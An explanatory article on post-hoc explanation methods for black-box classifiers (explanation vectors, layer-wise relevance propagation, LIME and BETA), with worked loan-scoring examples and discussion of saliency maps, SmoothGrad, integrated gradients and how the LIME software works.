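# How LIME, BETA, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient vectors explain the decisions of black-box models

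## What it means to explain a decision after the fact

Post-hoc explanation methods take a trained machine-learning model and explain why it gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. The need for them is fairly new. *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, 2017) recounts that early artificial-intelligence programs reasoned by logical steps over symbols a person could read, and could supply a trace of those steps as their explanation. A neural network can't supply such a trace, because its output comes from a long series of multiplications and additions whose individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. Between 2010 and 2017 researchers proposed four methods that offer different kinds of explanation: explanation vectors, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and BETA (Black Box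 Explanations through Transparent Approximations).

A person who earns $40,000 a year, owes $30,000 and has missed two payments in the past year applies for a loan. The bank's model gives a low score, the bank refuses, and the applicant asks why. The CFPB, the US federal consumer finance regulator, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and its commentary adds that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, says a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". European law requires more. In a February 2025 judgment on automated credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles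 it actually applied.

Even a lender willing to disclose everything would need to know which question the applicant wanted answered. The applicant might ask which small change would alter the score, and in which direction, which explanation vectors show. LRP instead computes how the score divides among income, debts and missed payments. If the applicant wants to know what would have happened with the missed payments or the debts removed from the file, LIME builds its explanation from many trials of that kind. A lawyer might prefer a rule that covers the case, such as "applicants with income under $50,000, debts of at least $20,000 and two or more missed payments are refused", and BETA produces rules of this form. A correct answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) notes that gradients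 measure how sensitive a prediction is to local changes, whereas LRP splits the prediction into additive contributions.

### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A feature is one item of the input: here income, debts or missed payments, in a photograph the brightness of a pixel, in a text perhaps the presence of a word. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". Most classifiers do so by computing a number, the score, and comparing it with a threshold. The simplest kind is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. Suppose the bank uses

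score = 0.5 + 0.5 × income − 0.5 × debts − 1 × missed payments,

with income and debts in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores above zero. The applicant gets 0.5 + 2 − 1.5 − 2 = −1.

Many classifiers then turn the score into a class probability, an estimate of the chance that the input belongs to a given class. For two classes the usual formula is p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which converts a score of −1 into a 27% probability of "approve". A score that converts in this way is called a logit, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The same change in the logit changes the probability much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%, so it matters which of the two an explanation is about. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, explains the logit, while explanation vectors use the probability.

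The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output rises as that feature rises and the others stay fixed. For the linear score, the slopes are the weights. For the probability, they are the weights multiplied by p(1 − p), here about 0.197, which gives +0.10 for income, −0.10 for debts and −0.20 for missed payments. These slopes are exact only for very small changes. One fewer missed payment would bring the score to 0 and the probability to 50%, a gain of 23 percentage points rather than the 20 estimated from the slope.

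This model is simple enough to understand without an explanation method. Its score of −1 is the sum of the terms +2, −1.5 and −2 and the constant 0.5. Removing the missed payments raises the score to +1 and the probability to 73%. Simple arithmetic also confirms that the lawyer's rule always holds.

This does not work for a neural network, which consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, usually adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. One common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a network has one ReLU unit that computes debts + missed payments − 4, and the score is 1 minus twice the unit's activation. For the applicant, the sum is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the score is −1, the same refusal as before.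 A further $10,000 of debts would lower the score by another 2 points. For somebody who owes $10,000 and has missed one payment, the sum is −2, the activation is 0 and the score is +1. A further $10,000 of debts would not change that score, so no single list of weights is right for both people. Real networks contain thousands or millions of units, and the set of active ones changes from input to input.

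### One output or the whole model

"Post-hoc" is Latin for "after this". Holzinger and colleagues borrow the term from legal usage and contrast it with "ante-hoc" systems, such as linear regression and decision trees, which people can interpret directly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic explanations, which are part of the model's own computation, from post-hoc ones, which come from a separate procedure run on the trained model. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the prediction as coming first and the explanation afterwards. Because the prediction does not depend on the explanation, a wrong explanation does not change the model's accuracy, so ordinary accuracy tests will not detect it.

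A local explanation covers a model's output for one input, while a global explanation covers its behaviour over all inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both precisely for explanations that are themselves simple models. A simple model explains the black box locally if it has low complexity and makes few errors in imitating the black box on inputs within a chosen radius of the one being explained. It explains the black box globally if it does as well over the whole region where people mean to use the black box. The user chooses the radius and how to measure distance, and these choices can change the explanation. In the ReLU example, a small circle around the refused applicant contains only people for whom extra debts take off 2 points per $10,000. A wide circle also includes people for whom extra debts take off nothing, so the best simple model for it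 will give a figure in between.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a black box, either everywhere or near one input. LIME fits a local surrogate and BETA a global one. Explanation vectors and LRP, at least in their basic form, need no surrogate. They return an attribution, a list of numbers, one per feature, that measure how much each feature counted for an output. LIME also produces an attribution, from its surrogate's weights, but BETA's rules contain no such numbers. Sarpong and Commey use "explanation" more broadly than "attribution", to include rules, examples and counterfactuals (accounts of what would have had to be different). They reserve "interpretability" for how far a person can predict, check or change a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A global explanation does not have to be a surrogate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025)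 gives the example of the partial dependence plot, a graph of how the predicted outcome varies with a feature across an entire dataset.

All of these explanations describe the model, not the world. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. If a bank's model gives people lower scores for having lived at their address only a short time, an explanation that names length of residence is correct, even if moving house has no effect on anyone's ability to repay. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

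### Two meanings of "black box"

Rudin uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or one that its owner keeps secret. Some models are both, and others are only one. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tried LRP on an image network that came with the open-source package Caffe. Anyone could download that network, but they would have learned very little from reading its weights. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but, on Rudin's evidence, probably not complicated. An investigator studying an open but complicated model at least knows which variables go in and what form the model has. With a secret model, the investigator may not even be able to submit a test case.

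In work on post-hoc explanation, a black-box model is normally one whose reasoning people cannot follow, even if its code and weights are available. Auditors tend to use "black-box" to describe a level of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access means that an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs, while white-box access includes access to the weights, activations and gradients. LRP needs white-box access, but the models it explains are still black boxes in the first sense.

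### What each method needs

The methods ask for different amounts of access, and they do not all explain the same output.

| Method | What the user must have | Output explained | Scope | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation vectors | The derivative of the class probability, or an imitation model that has one | Class probability | One input | A slope for each feature |
| LRP | The weights, and the activations for this input | Score | One input | A share of the score for each feature |
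| LIME | The model's outputs for altered versions of the input | Class probability, or a yes-or-no output | One input | Weights for a few readable components, such as words |
| BETA | A dataset and the model's label for each case in it | Label | Whole model | If-then rules, grouped by region |

LIME and BETA use only a model's outputs, not its internals. This makes them model-agnostic, meaning that they work for any class of model, and Innani and colleagues point out that methods like LIME can therefore be applied to a vendor's closed product. LIME has to generate new inputs and run the model on them. BETA works from a dataset and the labels the model has already given it, so an outsider might need only a stored record of past applications and decisions, even if the bank allowed no further queries.

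Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), by contrast, requires access to the model's layers, because it works backwards from the score through each of them. Bach and colleagues apply it to neural networks and also to older, non-neural image classifiers whose computation splits into stages.

Explanation vectors fall between methods that need access to a model's internals and methods that need only its outputs. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) take the gradient of the class probability directly where the model supplies one. Some classifiers supply only a label, which has no useful slope because it stays constant and then jumps. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fit a second, smooth classifier to imitate the first and differentiate the imitation. This requires only the original classifier's outputs, but the slopes belong to the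 imitation and are only as good as its match with the original.

Lists of methods often put BETA beside LIME, which is misleading. Holzinger and colleagues, for instance, define post-hoc systems as aiming at local explanations of a specific decision, give LIME as their representative example, and name BETA as another. But *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017), which introduced BETA, aims to explain a classifier's behaviour "as a whole (i.e., globally)". BETA can give the refused applicant only the rule that covers the case, and everyone else who meets the rule's conditions gets the same one. An applicant whom no rule covers gets a default label, which is hardly a reason.

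### Four papers in seven years

In 2010, Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain individual predictions from any classifier, which they thought only decision trees allowed at the time. Existing feature-selection methods ranked features for a whole dataset. In 2015, Bach and colleagues asked how much each pixel in an image contributes to a classifier's score. They argued that a gradient could not answer this, because the slope of a function at a point has no direct relation to its value there. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin were concerned with whether a doctor should act on a prediction and whether a company should put a model into use. They wanted explanations for any model, in terms people can read even when the model's own features are unreadable, and they doubted that anyone could make sense of a gradient with hundreds of significant entries. To explain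 the whole model, they proposed showing people a small, well-chosen set of explanations of individual predictions. Lakkaraju and colleagues objected in 2017 that such a set does not make clear which explanation applies to which inputs, and designed BETA so that every rule states the region where it holds.

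## Explanation vectors: the gradient at one input

Baehrens and colleagues call the gradient of a class probability an explanation vector. They define it separately for an ideal classifier, a trained model that outputs probabilities, and a trained model that outputs only labels.

### The three definitions

The ideal classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, has the true probability of every class and always picks the most probable one. Its explanation vector at an input x₀ is

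ζ(x₀) = the gradient of P(true class ≠ chosen class | x) at x = x₀.

An explanation vector is the gradient, at one input, of the probability that the classifier is wrong. A positive entry means raising that feature makes the chosen class less likely, so the vector points away from the current decision.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. For a trained model with two classes, the definition therefore uses the model's own estimate p(x) that the input belongs to the positive class:

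η(x₀) = the gradient of p(x) at x = x₀.

A positive entry in η means that raising the feature makes the positive class more likely, whichever class the model predicted. ζ and η have the same signs for an input in the negative class and opposite signs for one in the positive class, so interpreting an explanation vector requires knowing which of the two it is.

Suppose a model computes p = 1/(1 + e^(−(2x₁ − x₂))). As in the loan example, each slope is the feature's weight times p(1 − p). At the point (1, 1), the score is 1, p is 0.731 and p(1 − p) is 0.197, so η is about (0.393, −0.197). The model predicts the positive class here, so ζ has the opposite signs and is about (−0.393, 0.197).

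At (3, 1) the score is 5 and p is 0.993. The vector is now (0.013, −0.007), which points the same way but is about 30 times shorter, because p is so close to 1 that a small change in the input hardly moves it. p is this high because x₁ is high, even though the vector's entry for x₁ is small. The vector's length shows how easily the prediction would move, not how much evidence supports it, so comparing the two vectors entry by entry can wrongly suggest that x₁ barely mattered at (3, 1).

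Each entry also depends on its feature's units. If x₁ were a length in metres, switching to centimetres would make its slope 100 times smaller. Baehrens and colleagues rescaled the features of their flower and chemistry data using the mean and variance of the training set, which makes slopes for different features roughly comparable.

### Imitating a model that outputs only labels

A support vector machine (SVM), a popular type of classifier at the time, computes a score but outputs only which side of a threshold the score falls on. The gradient of that score can be misleading because, with a common choice of settings, the score approaches zero far from the training data, where its gradient can point towards the wrong class.

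Baehrens and colleagues ignore the score and build a surrogate from the black box's labels alone, using Parzen windows. They first relabel the training points with the black box's predictions, then place a bell-shaped bump of width σ on each point. The estimated probability of a class at x is the total height at x of the bumps on that class's points, divided by the total height of all the bumps there. The explanation vector is the gradient at x of the estimated probability of all classes other than the one the black box chose. They choose the σ for which the surrogate and the black box disagree on the fewest points. They can use the black box to label as many extra points as they like, but they warn that fitting the surrogate takes care when there are many features.

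However, two imitations can match the black box on every label and still have very different slopes. Suppose there is one feature and two training points, and the black box labels x = 0 negative and x = 2 positive, switching at x = 1. The imitation is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 1)/σ²)), which gives the same labels as the black box whether σ is 1 or 0.5. Its slope at x = 0 is 0.21 with σ = 1, about 80 times the slope of 0.0027 with σ = 0.5.

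The paper shows the same problem in two dimensions. When the authors chose the width that best fit an SVM's labels, σ = 0.00069, they got useful vectors only along the class borders and zeros everywhere inside. A width of 0.1 also gave vectors inside the regions, pointing towards the other class. At 1.0 the approximation was too coarse, and some vectors pointed the wrong way. The authors suggest that the middle width may be more useful in practice, although it has lower fidelity than the narrowest, meaning that it matches the SVM less accurately. They also point out that two classifiers that agree on all labels get exactly the same estimated vectors. This holds even if one classifier is confident where the other is close to chance.

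### Flowers, digits and molecules

The first experiment used the Iris dataset, which gives petal and sepal measurements for 150 flowers of three species. The classifier had to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, and it labelled each flower by a vote among the four most similar training flowers. It made 4 mistakes on 50 test flowers. The explanation vectors showed that the classifier distinguished the other two species from *versicolor* mainly by their petals, which are smaller in *Iris setosa* and larger in *Iris virginica*. A ranking of features for the whole dataset could have shown that petal size matters, but not that both smaller and larger petals count against *versicolor*.

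The second experiment used an SVM trained to tell handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images. The Parzen imitation classified 2% of the test images differently from the SVM. The researchers moved each digit in equal steps along its own vector and drew the results to make the vectors readable. Several twos acquired the missing strokes of an eight. One training "two" was really a dash included in the dataset by mistake, and its vector marked the strokes to add and remove. Some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep inside the cluster of eights, and the vectors for test images were less distinct than those for training images. The researchers judged all this by eye. They computed each vector only once, at the original digit, so the later steps rely on slopes that may no longer hold.

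The mutagenicity study is a stronger test because chemists already knew much about what makes a compound mutagenic. Mutagenic compounds cause mutations in DNA, which makes them unsuitable for most drugs. Baehrens and colleagues had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They used 2,000 compounds for training and 4,512 for testing. Their model was a Gaussian process classifier, which outputs a probability with an exact gradient, so they didn't need a second model to approximate it. Given a random pair of one mutagenic and one non-mutagenic compound, the classifier gave the mutagenic one a higher probability about 84% of the time.

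The data covered ten toxicophores, substructures known to cause mutations. Nine of them had mostly positive gradients across the test compounds. In a ranking of all 142 substructures from highest to lowest average gradient, those nine had a mean rank of 19, where chance would give about 72. Five substructures known to counteract toxicophores had a mean rank of 138. The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds contained it, and the random split left too few of them in the training set for the model to learn its effect.

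The vectors also showed differences between steroids and other compounds that an average over all compounds would have hidden. Epoxide, one of the nine toxicophores, had a positive gradient in almost every non-steroid that contained it, but a gradient just below zero in almost every steroid. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to epoxide's effect, but the model was not given this information. The vectors suggested that steroids have a similar but weaker immunity to another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine. The researchers had not seen this second immunity discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

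These results are good evidence that the model and the explanations were both right, but they don't test the explanations separately. If the model had learned bad chemistry, a correct explanation of it would have contradicted the textbooks. The features are also whole-number counts, while a slope describes the effect of adding a small fraction of an epoxide. Adding a whole one could have a different effect.

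### When the slope is zero

The gradient is zero at the top of a peak, even if the prediction depends on a single feature. Suppose the predicted probability is p = e^(−x₁²), which depends only on x₁. At x₁ = 0, p is 1 and its slopes along x₁ and x₂ are both zero. Baehrens and colleagues describe this case with three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from its neighbours.

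They propose using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. For 1 − p, the probability of the other class, the entry for x₁ at the peak of p is 2 and the other entries are 0. The most influential direction is the one in which 1 − p curves upward most (the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue), here the x₁ axis. This identifies the relevant feature but not a sign, since a move either way along the axis weakens the prediction.

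If the probability is constant around the input, the second derivatives are also zero, so the Hessian provides no extra information. A wider Parzen imitation can restore a slope for inputs not too far from a class border. For inputs deep inside a flat region, the authors suggested only future work on methods that use distances to the border.

Outliers cause the opposite problem. A single odd training point can distort the model locally, and the gradient near that distortion changes more sharply than the prediction does. The paper's appendix suggests averaging the gradients over a small box around the input, an idea researchers used again for image networks seven years later.

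### Saliency maps and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They cite the 2010 paper for a similar technique, but they differentiate the score of a class instead of its probability, which takes one backward pass through the network. For each pixel, they then keep the largest absolute slope among its colour channels. The result is a saliency map, an image whose brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. In the two-feature example the score is 2x₁ − x₂, so the saliency values are (2, 1) at both (1, 1) and (3, 1). The values no longer shrink when the model is nearly certain, but they don't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the score.

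Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in an international image-recognition contest. They started from the brightest pixels, extended the region to neighbouring areas of similar colour, and drew a box around it. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from class labels, with no information on where the objects were.

Raw saliency maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) traced the slopes for one pixel while changing a photograph of a gazelle too slightly for a person to notice. The slopes changed sharply, although the network classified every version correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Noise of 10–20% of the image's brightness range worked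 best, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than the raw ones. They judged this by eye because there was no ground truth, so the comparison doesn't show that the averaged maps are more accurate.

SmoothGrad also explains something slightly different from the original model. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging the signed slopes gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but averaging their absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. If a slope alternates between +1 and −1 across the noisy copies, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid brightness range, and these impossible images introduce further noise.

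Smilkov and colleagues admitted that the scattered pixels in a gradient map might be central to the network's decision. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that this grain reflects the network's own reliance on fine detail, which they trace to the sharp corner in the ReLU function. They trained networks that differed only in how much that corner was rounded off, and measured the grain of each map by its average spatial frequency. On a dataset of small photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.390 for the ordinary network and 0.202 for a rounded one. SmoothGrad lowered the ordinary network's score only to 0.286. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference of 0.104 an "explanation gap", because the smoother map no longer describes the original network. For two large pretrained networks the gap was much smaller,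 0.017 and 0.001. The measure cannot show whether the plain gradient is a good explanation, because it takes that gradient as its standard and so gives it a gap of zero by definition.

### Integrated gradients

Smoothing doesn't help much on a wide plateau. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only feature and has raised the output from 0 to 1.

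Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line.

In the plateau example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

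The method also solves the problem at (3, 1) in the two-feature example. From a baseline of (0, 0), where p is 0.5, integrated gradients assign +0.592 to x₁ and −0.099 to x₂, which add up to the rise of 0.493. These values explain the model's whole rise from 50% to 99%, but the effect of a small change at (3, 1) is still given by the explanation vector, which is the gradient there.

Integrated gradients requires 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one, and somebody has to choose a baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets zero because it matches the baseline, even if it belongs to the object that the network recognised. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so a single gradient times the distance from the baseline gives the same result, as *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes, but the two can differ in a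 ReLU network. The original paper argued from axioms that the straight line is the natural choice of path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, and it supplies four sets of axioms that each make integrated gradients the only solution within a class of methods.

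### Changing the gradient but not the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more basic objection to saliency maps. A network with several classes computes one logit per class and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. That quantity can be any function of the input, and its gradient then appears in the saliency map.

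A network can implement the two-feature model with logit 2x₁ − x₂ for class A and 0 for class B. The gradient of A's logit is then (2, −1). Adding −2x₁ + 5x₂ to both logits changes them to 4x₂ for A and −2x₁ + 5x₂ for B. The difference between them is still 2x₁ − x₂, so every probability stays the same. But the gradient of A's logit is now (0, 4), and a saliency map would show x₁ as having no influence, even though the prediction depends mostly on x₁.

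This objection doesn't apply to explanation vectors, because they are gradients of the probability, which hasn't changed. A weaker objection from the same paper's appendix does apply. Adding a small, fast ripple such as 0.001 × sin(1000x) changes the output by at most 0.001 but the slope by as much as 1. Srinivas and Fleuret make this point about the training loss, but it applies equally to a probability. They add that the loss gradient is close to zero when a model is very confident, so small accidents of training can dominate it. The tiny vector at (3, 1) would be vulnerable in the same way.

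Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, real saliency maps often highlight the right object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that an ordinary classifier's logits also capture which images are typical of each class, and that the gradients reflect this more than the decision between classes. When they trained one network to model the images better and another to model them worse, the first had clearer gradients and the second had noisier ones. The first network's gradients were also more accurate than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels the ordinary network could do without. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that saliency maps work by showing how their own network decides. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners against using logit gradients for interpretation.

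A model's owner could deliberately make its gradients misleading. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes image classifiers trained so that their gradients highlight an arbitrary patch in the top left corner. The classifiers lost no accuracy, but their SmoothGrad maps also became uninterpretable. For language models, *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) found that plain gradients and SmoothGrad were easy to manipulate and integrated gradients were the hardest.

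### Plain gradients in 2026

Researchers still use plain gradients, largely because they are fast to compute. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends gradient maps for rapid inspection and debugging, but warns that attractive maps may not reflect what the model has learned. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) treats the plain gradient and integrated gradients as the two standard gradient-based methods, and tries to improve their maps by changing how the model is trained. It differentiates the logit of the predicted class, which Srinivas and Fleuret advised against.

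*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) compared the methods on images where the relevant pixels are known, again using logits. In the first three tasks, a small network had to recognise a four-pixel shape in an 8-by-8-pixel image. In the last, a larger network classified rendered scenes by whether metal or rubber objects dominated. The table gives the overlap between the pixels each method highlighted and the relevant ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

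| Task | Random map | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape brighter than its background | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.218 |
| Shape multiplies the background's brightness | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| Shape at a random place and angle | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.540 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.109 |

The plain gradient beat a random map on all three shape tasks but scored slightly below it on the rendered scenes. Integrated gradients did far better when the shape moved, but worse than random on two of the other tasks. They took 132 milliseconds per image on the rendered scenes, compared with 11 for the plain gradient. The scores for the scenes are harder to interpret because every object counts as relevant, while the network may have needed only some of them.

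All the methods failed on a further task in which the class depended on an exclusive-or of the shape's pixels. The effect of changing one pixel therefore depended on the values of the others. Katakam concludes that such tasks need second-order methods, which use the kind of information that Baehrens and colleagues looked for in the Hessian.

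## LIME: fitting a simple model around one input

An explanation vector describes the effect of a very slight change in one feature. LIME makes much bigger changes, removing whole words or image patches from the input, often many at once. It records the black-box model's output for each altered version and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues required the linear model to match the black box only near the explained input.

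### The algorithm

LIME starts from an interpretable representation of the input, a list of ones and zeros. For a text, each entry shows whether a particular word is present. For a photograph, each entry shows whether a particular superpixel (a connected patch of similar pixels) is present. The original input has a one in every entry. The black box may use quite different features, such as word embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent words).

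LIME then makes many altered versions of the input. For each one, it randomly selects how many parts to keep and which ones, removes the rest, and runs the black box on the result. It usually records the probability of one class. If there are several classes, each gets its own explanation.

A version that has lost one word tells more about the model's behaviour near the input than a version that has lost nearly all of them. Each altered version z therefore gets a weight

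π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is its distance from the original input x and σ is the kernel width. A version at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for texts, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and ordinary straight-line distance for images.

The explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

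Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where f(z) is the black box's output for an altered version, z′ is that version's list of ones and zeros, and the sum runs over all the samples. The sum is the local loss, which is large if the surrogate is wrong about versions close to the input. Ω measures the surrogate's complexity. For a decision tree it could be the depth, but the 2016 paper uses only linear surrogates and sets Ω to zero if at most K weights differ from zero and to infinity otherwise. K is thus a firm limit on the length of the explanation.

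Finding the best K words out of several hundred would require comparing too many combinations. LIME instead uses the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Under a heavy penalty, every weight is zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the model one after another, beginning with the one most closely correlated with the output, and LIME stops when it has K of them. It then removes the penalty, which would shrink the weights, and fits the K features again by weighted least squares.

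LIME's running time depends on the speed of the black box and the number of samples, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, using 5,000 samples on a laptop, LIME took less than 3 seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest, a model that combined 1,000 decision trees in this case. An explanation for Inception, Google's image network, took about 10 minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain predictions from two classifiers. The first, Inception, gave a photograph of an acoustic guitar a 32% probability of "electric guitar" and 24% of "acoustic guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard as the evidence for "electric guitar", which makes the mistake understandable. The second classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. For one post, however, LIME listed the words "Posting", "Host" and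 "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

The paper also describes two limits of LIME. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" relies on the colour of the whole image, so no list of patches can explain it. Some models are so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate fits them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the surrogate's error on the samples and showing it to the user.

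### A review of two words

Suppose a classifier gives the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. Removing one or both words produces three other versions, and the table shows the classifier's output for all four.

| Text | Model's probability | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The surrogate in the last column is fitted using each version once, with equal weights. A word's weight is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not" this is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and for "bad" it is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The intercept, which is the surrogate's prediction for the empty text, is 0.3. For the full review the surrogate predicts 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.6, but the model outputs 0.8.

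Removing "bad" from the review cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, while adding it to an empty text cuts it from 0.5 to 0.1. The word therefore raises the probability by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. A weighted sum of separate words cannot express this interaction. The two effects cancel in the average, so a user who read LIME's explanation would conclude that "bad" made no difference.

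The result also depends on the kernel width. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) gives the formula that the released LIME software uses for texts. With the default width, the full review gets a weight of 1, each one-word version 0.50 and the empty text 0.0003. Fitting the same four outputs with these weights gives 0.7 for "not", 0.4 for "bad" and an intercept of −0.3. The surrogate now matches the model on the full review, but it predicts an impossible probability of −0.3 for the empty text. The 0.4 for "bad" correctly describes the effect of removing that word from this review, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model generally treats "bad" as praise.

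### The released software

Unlike the 2016 paper, the open-source LIME package fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, although the penalty has almost no effect with thousands of samples. The package also divides by 2σ² instead of σ² in the kernel, so distant samples get more weight than in the paper's formula at the same width setting. Other defaults depend on the type of data. Mardaoui and Garreau describe the defaults for text, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes those for images, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes those for tables.

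| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry is 1 if | The word is present | The patch is unaltered | The value is in the same range as the input's |
| How LIME makes a sample | Removes a random number of words | Flips a coin for each patch | Draws a random range for each feature, then a value within it |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance depends on | Share of words removed | Share of patches altered | Number of features outside the input's range |

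For texts, the software removes every occurrence of each word it chooses. It is equally likely to remove any number of distinct words, from one to all of them, so about half the samples lose more than half their vocabulary. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, the default kernel still gives a sample that has lost half its words a weight of 0.50, and the weight falls to 0.02 only when 90% are gone. The explanation of a long review therefore depends partly on texts that hardly resemble it.

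For images, the software flips a coin for each patch, so most samples lose about half their patches. The paper's procedure would also produce many nearly complete and nearly empty images. It greys out the missing patches, while the software fills each one with its own average colour by default, or with a fixed colour if the user chooses one.

The 2016 paper did not cover tables, but LIME's software does. It divides the values of each numerical feature into four ranges, or bins, with equal numbers of training cases in each. An explanation can then show that an income between $30,000 and $45,000 counted against an applicant, which is more informative than naming income alone. The software draws each feature independently, so in a medical table it may combine a small child's age with an adult's weight. The surrogate will then depend on how the model handles impossible patients.

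### Choosing which explanations to show

Ribeiro and colleagues use a procedure called submodular pick to choose the small set of explanations that represents the whole model. It looks for explanations that together cover the most important features.

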